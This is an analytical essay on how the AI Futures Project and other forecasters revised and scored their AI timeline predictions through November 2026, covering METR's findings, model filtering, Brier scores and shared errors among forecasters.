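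AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, as objecting that the model behind the scenario's dates had neither a strong conceptual justification nor validation against existing data. The group replied that it had never told people to trust the model completely and that it also used other evidence. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the group's dates can differ from the model's, and anyone scoring the forecasts has to choose which dates to use.

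### Four revisions

The dates below are medians. Before November they are for full automation of coding, except where the table names another milestone.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| Around December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
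| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, in large part because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland's own median moved by only about two years. Lifland had already set it later than the old model's median of December 2028 to allow for unknown mistakes in that model.

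By April 2026, METR's time horizon was growing faster than the group had expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon that full coding automation would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. By this simple calculation, roughly a third of the 17-month change in Kokotajlo's median came from his judgment of one model.

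In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate when coding would be fully automated, one extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the other how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version of the coding method, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo assumed a starting speed-up of twofold, a five-month doubling time and full automation at a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

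This method's accuracy depends on the estimate of the present speed-up. It would give a date of September 2027 with the fourfold figure from a survey of Anthropic's staff, but spring 2030 with a factor of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound.

All three methods gave similar dates in the AI Futures Project's full model, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. The agreement was weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and then fed them into one model of how fast AI improves. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple version before choosing some of the inputs.

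A forecaster who expects to shorten a forecast next month should shorten it now, so revisions should be about equally likely to go either way. Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast once and shortened it three times. Four fair coin flips give at least three matching results 62.5% of the time, so this sequence is no evidence of bias.

### Grading the scenario by its pace

The big milestones are still in the future, but forecasters can check the smaller predictions along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers with events up to the end of 2025. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario described, then raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The August update gave a range of 70–90%.

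These averages cover very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's model, but at 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

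The method of averaging also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

They converted the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline, which runs about 32 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those months become 49, so superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff moved the date to mid-2030.

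This is a sensible check on the early part of the scenario, but it is less useful for takeoff, because assuming a constant pace means assuming that the scenario has the right shape. In *AI 2027*, most of the progress comes late, once AI is doing the research, so two forecasts that agree about 2025 could disagree completely about 2027.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% came mostly from measures not directly related to AI's real-world abilities, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied on the blog that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. By November the group thought that AI's speed-up of research, the measure most relevant to takeoff, was five months ahead of the scenario. The change from far behind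 to ahead took nine months and was mostly due to METR's report on one company.

### The revision of November 10, 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The benchmark estimate puts the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9. AI's share of that increase is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level.

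The size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a 1.3-fold or 3-fold acceleration, which would make AI's contribution 1.2-fold or 2.6-fold. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.45-fold. The calculation also assumes that the effects of the different causes are added together. If they multiply, and other causes raised the pace by 18%, AI's contribution would be 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6-fold.

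Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The group responded by making its predicted dates much earlier. Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and now everyone who wrote the update thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

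The group used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speed-up of research for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
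| Growth in staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |

The new methods agree fairly well, but the three methods in August did too, and the forecast still changed within three months. Most of the new methods also rely on Anthropic's data. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute.

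### Filtering simulated futures

The earliest date comes from the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how AI affects research. Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged but kept only the futures in which AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In half of those futures, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027.

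Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from new data, and it makes the model consistent with what forecasters believe about the present. But an exact filter treats an uncertain estimate as fact. The invented example below, with three kinds of simulated future, shows how much this can matter if an outside assessor sometimes overestimates AI's effect.

| AI's true speed-up | Share of futures before the estimate | Chance of an estimate near 1.7 | Share after an exact filter | Share after allowing for error |
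|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80% | 5% | 0% | 43% |
| 1.4 | 16% | 20% | 0% | 35% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 50% | 100% | 22% |

Even after allowing for error, the fastest futures become more than five times as likely as before. The forecast should therefore move far, but not all the way, because slower futures were so much more likely to begin with that many estimates near 1.7 would be mistakes.

The filter also assumes that Anthropic is the leading developer, which is the company the model describes. If it is, slower progress elsewhere matters little, since one company is enough to build a superhuman AI researcher. But forecasters are looking at Anthropic partly because it seems unusually fast, so its figure may well be too high, and nobody has measured enough similar developers to correct it by partial pooling.

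A filter can also be right about the present for the wrong reason. Most futures that matched the 1.7 did so partly because AI already had good research taste, typically equal to a median human researcher's in September 2026. Evidence that AI has such taste is mixed. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary tests by P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training at Anthropic. If the speed-up came from faster coding, the filter kept too many futures in which AI was also close to doing the rest of the research.

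### Why a second data point slowed the forecast

The group then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. This condition made the predicted date later, even though growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months sounds fast.

One data point fixes the level of a curve but not its slope. Because the model had given 1.7 such a low probability, most of the futures that reached it had risen very steeply. Requiring 1.2 in May as well removed many of the steepest futures, which had been below 1.2 in May and were growing faster by November.

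For example, suppose we want to extrapolate when AI will speed up progress fivefold, assuming the speed-up factor minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

| Speed-up in May 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Time from 1.7 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.1 months | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | 8 months |
| 1.4 | 7.4 months | 19 months |

Changing the May figure by 0.2 lengthens the wait from eight months to 19. Nobody can measure AI's contribution to within 0.2, since even the estimate for November depends on a guess about causes. The second data point still helps, because without it the slope comes entirely from the model's assumptions.

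### What a 4% surprise says about the model

A forecaster who makes 25 independent predictions should expect one surprise that had only a 4% chance of happening. But this surprise was about how much AI speeds up AI research, which largely determines the model's forecast of takeoff.

Suppose the group had been 90% confident that its model was broadly right, and that a better model would have given the new figure a 30% chance instead of 4%. After the surprise, its confidence should fall to

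0.9 × 0.04 / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 55%.

On those numbers, the finding that makes the model predict an early takeoff is also a good reason to doubt the model. Filtering can't correct a model that leaves out something important, because it only chooses among futures the model can produce. If progress sped up for a reason outside the model, such as an unusually productive new training method, the filter will favor whichever assumptions come closest to reproducing the gain, and the forecast will project their consequences forward.

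Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been wrong, but they called that analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Until they know the reason, the February 2027 date is best read as what the old model implies if METR's figures are right. The simpler extrapolations depend less on the model's structure, but they leave out most of the feedback that would accelerate progress.

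### How other forecasters did

Forecasters often score a probability p with the Brier score, (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of AI surpassing top experts before 2028 and another gives 5%. The first scores 0.25 whatever happens, while the second scores 0.90 if it happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. One result can't show whose probabilities are reliable, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Reviewers therefore look at many smaller questions with earlier deadlines.

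Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd counted *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Some of the other forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd had joined in August 2025.

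The table adds results from the AI Futures Project's own grading and from a survey of forecasts for 2025 reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| Survey: FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
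| Survey: OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Most of the panel: METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April | Too slow |
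| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |

Forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions, but nearly all the wrong forecasts for 2026 predicted progress that was too slow. Todd's explanation for his own errors fits this pattern. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and all of those forecasts were too low.

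Those misses are therefore closer to one mistake than to many. They are good evidence that people underestimated the trend after 2024, but much weaker evidence that people will also underestimate it over the next few years. Someone who corrects for the mistake by assuming another acceleration could overestimate it.

Forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026.

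The AI Futures Project's recent dates will be hard to score even after they pass. Since August 2026 the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date won't count against the group if governments or companies slow AI down. This makes the question clearer, but it also leaves out the kind of prediction these forecasters have done worst on. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions since 2021 have mostly held up, while his political and cultural ones mostly haven't. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI developers by mid-2026, but DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

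### Reactions to the November revision

Several people outside the group also shortened their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many were making an update they should have made earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their faster progress for months.

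Davidson also shortened the expected time until AI fully automates AI research, and called this a strong update. But Davidson only moderately changed the estimated probability of an intelligence explosion afterwards, and is still unsure whether one would happen. The distinction matters because METR measured progress before full automation, and no company has yet shown what happens after it.

Tadepalli (2026) takes this objection further in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's report concerns AI research, so it can't show that an AI able to do that research would soon surpass experts in every other field, where useful training data may be harder to collect. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that position over the following weeks.

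Tadepalli also tested whether Anthropic's researchers could be working much faster. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, if the speed-up were sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.1 times for overall progress.

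This is a better survey question than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would give up. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2 rather than no AI, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The answers also come from OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff may get more from their models.

Google DeepMind's record also counts against the view that better internal AI now decides which company leads. Its public models were well behind in spring 2026 but had largely caught up by November, even though its own figures on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models.

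The accuracy of the original *AI 2027* scenario varies widely from one prediction to another. Naam compares its forecasts with real work inside companies and finds that, at 80% reliability, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times those OpenAI measured internally and 114 times Google's. The group behind the scenario graded overall progress at 70–90% of the pace it had predicted. Actual revenue was higher than the scenario predicted.

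### Shared cases and shared errors

Forecasters who disagree can learn from each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a forecast that estimated how much compute human-level AI would need by comparison with the brain. In 2023 Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives their median dates as 2053 and 2043 and describes both as too late.

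According to the retrospective, as quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, both forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. But both assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Cotra had taken the estimate mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task. Over five years, algorithms become about four times as efficient at 30% annual growth and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Because both forecasts made the same assumption, averaging them would not have reduced this error.

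Today's forecasters are at least as closely connected. Cotra, who concluded that a naive extrapolation from METR's report implies superintelligence within a year, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments. In his August estimate of AI's effect on coding, Kokotajlo drew on a private figure from Greenblatt and partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland. Tadepalli used Greenblatt's model to argue against the group's conclusion.

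Their forecasts have also moved in the same direction. In August 2025 Greenblatt lowered his probability of full research automation before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines a few months later.

Forecasters aren't wrong to move together when the evidence is good, but closely connected forecasters, like closely connected developers, may count as little more than one independent case. The sceptics have the same problem, since Naam and Tadepalli both rely heavily on the report OpenAI published about its own research in November. Much of the disagreement that month was between people extrapolating from Anthropic and others extrapolating from OpenAI.
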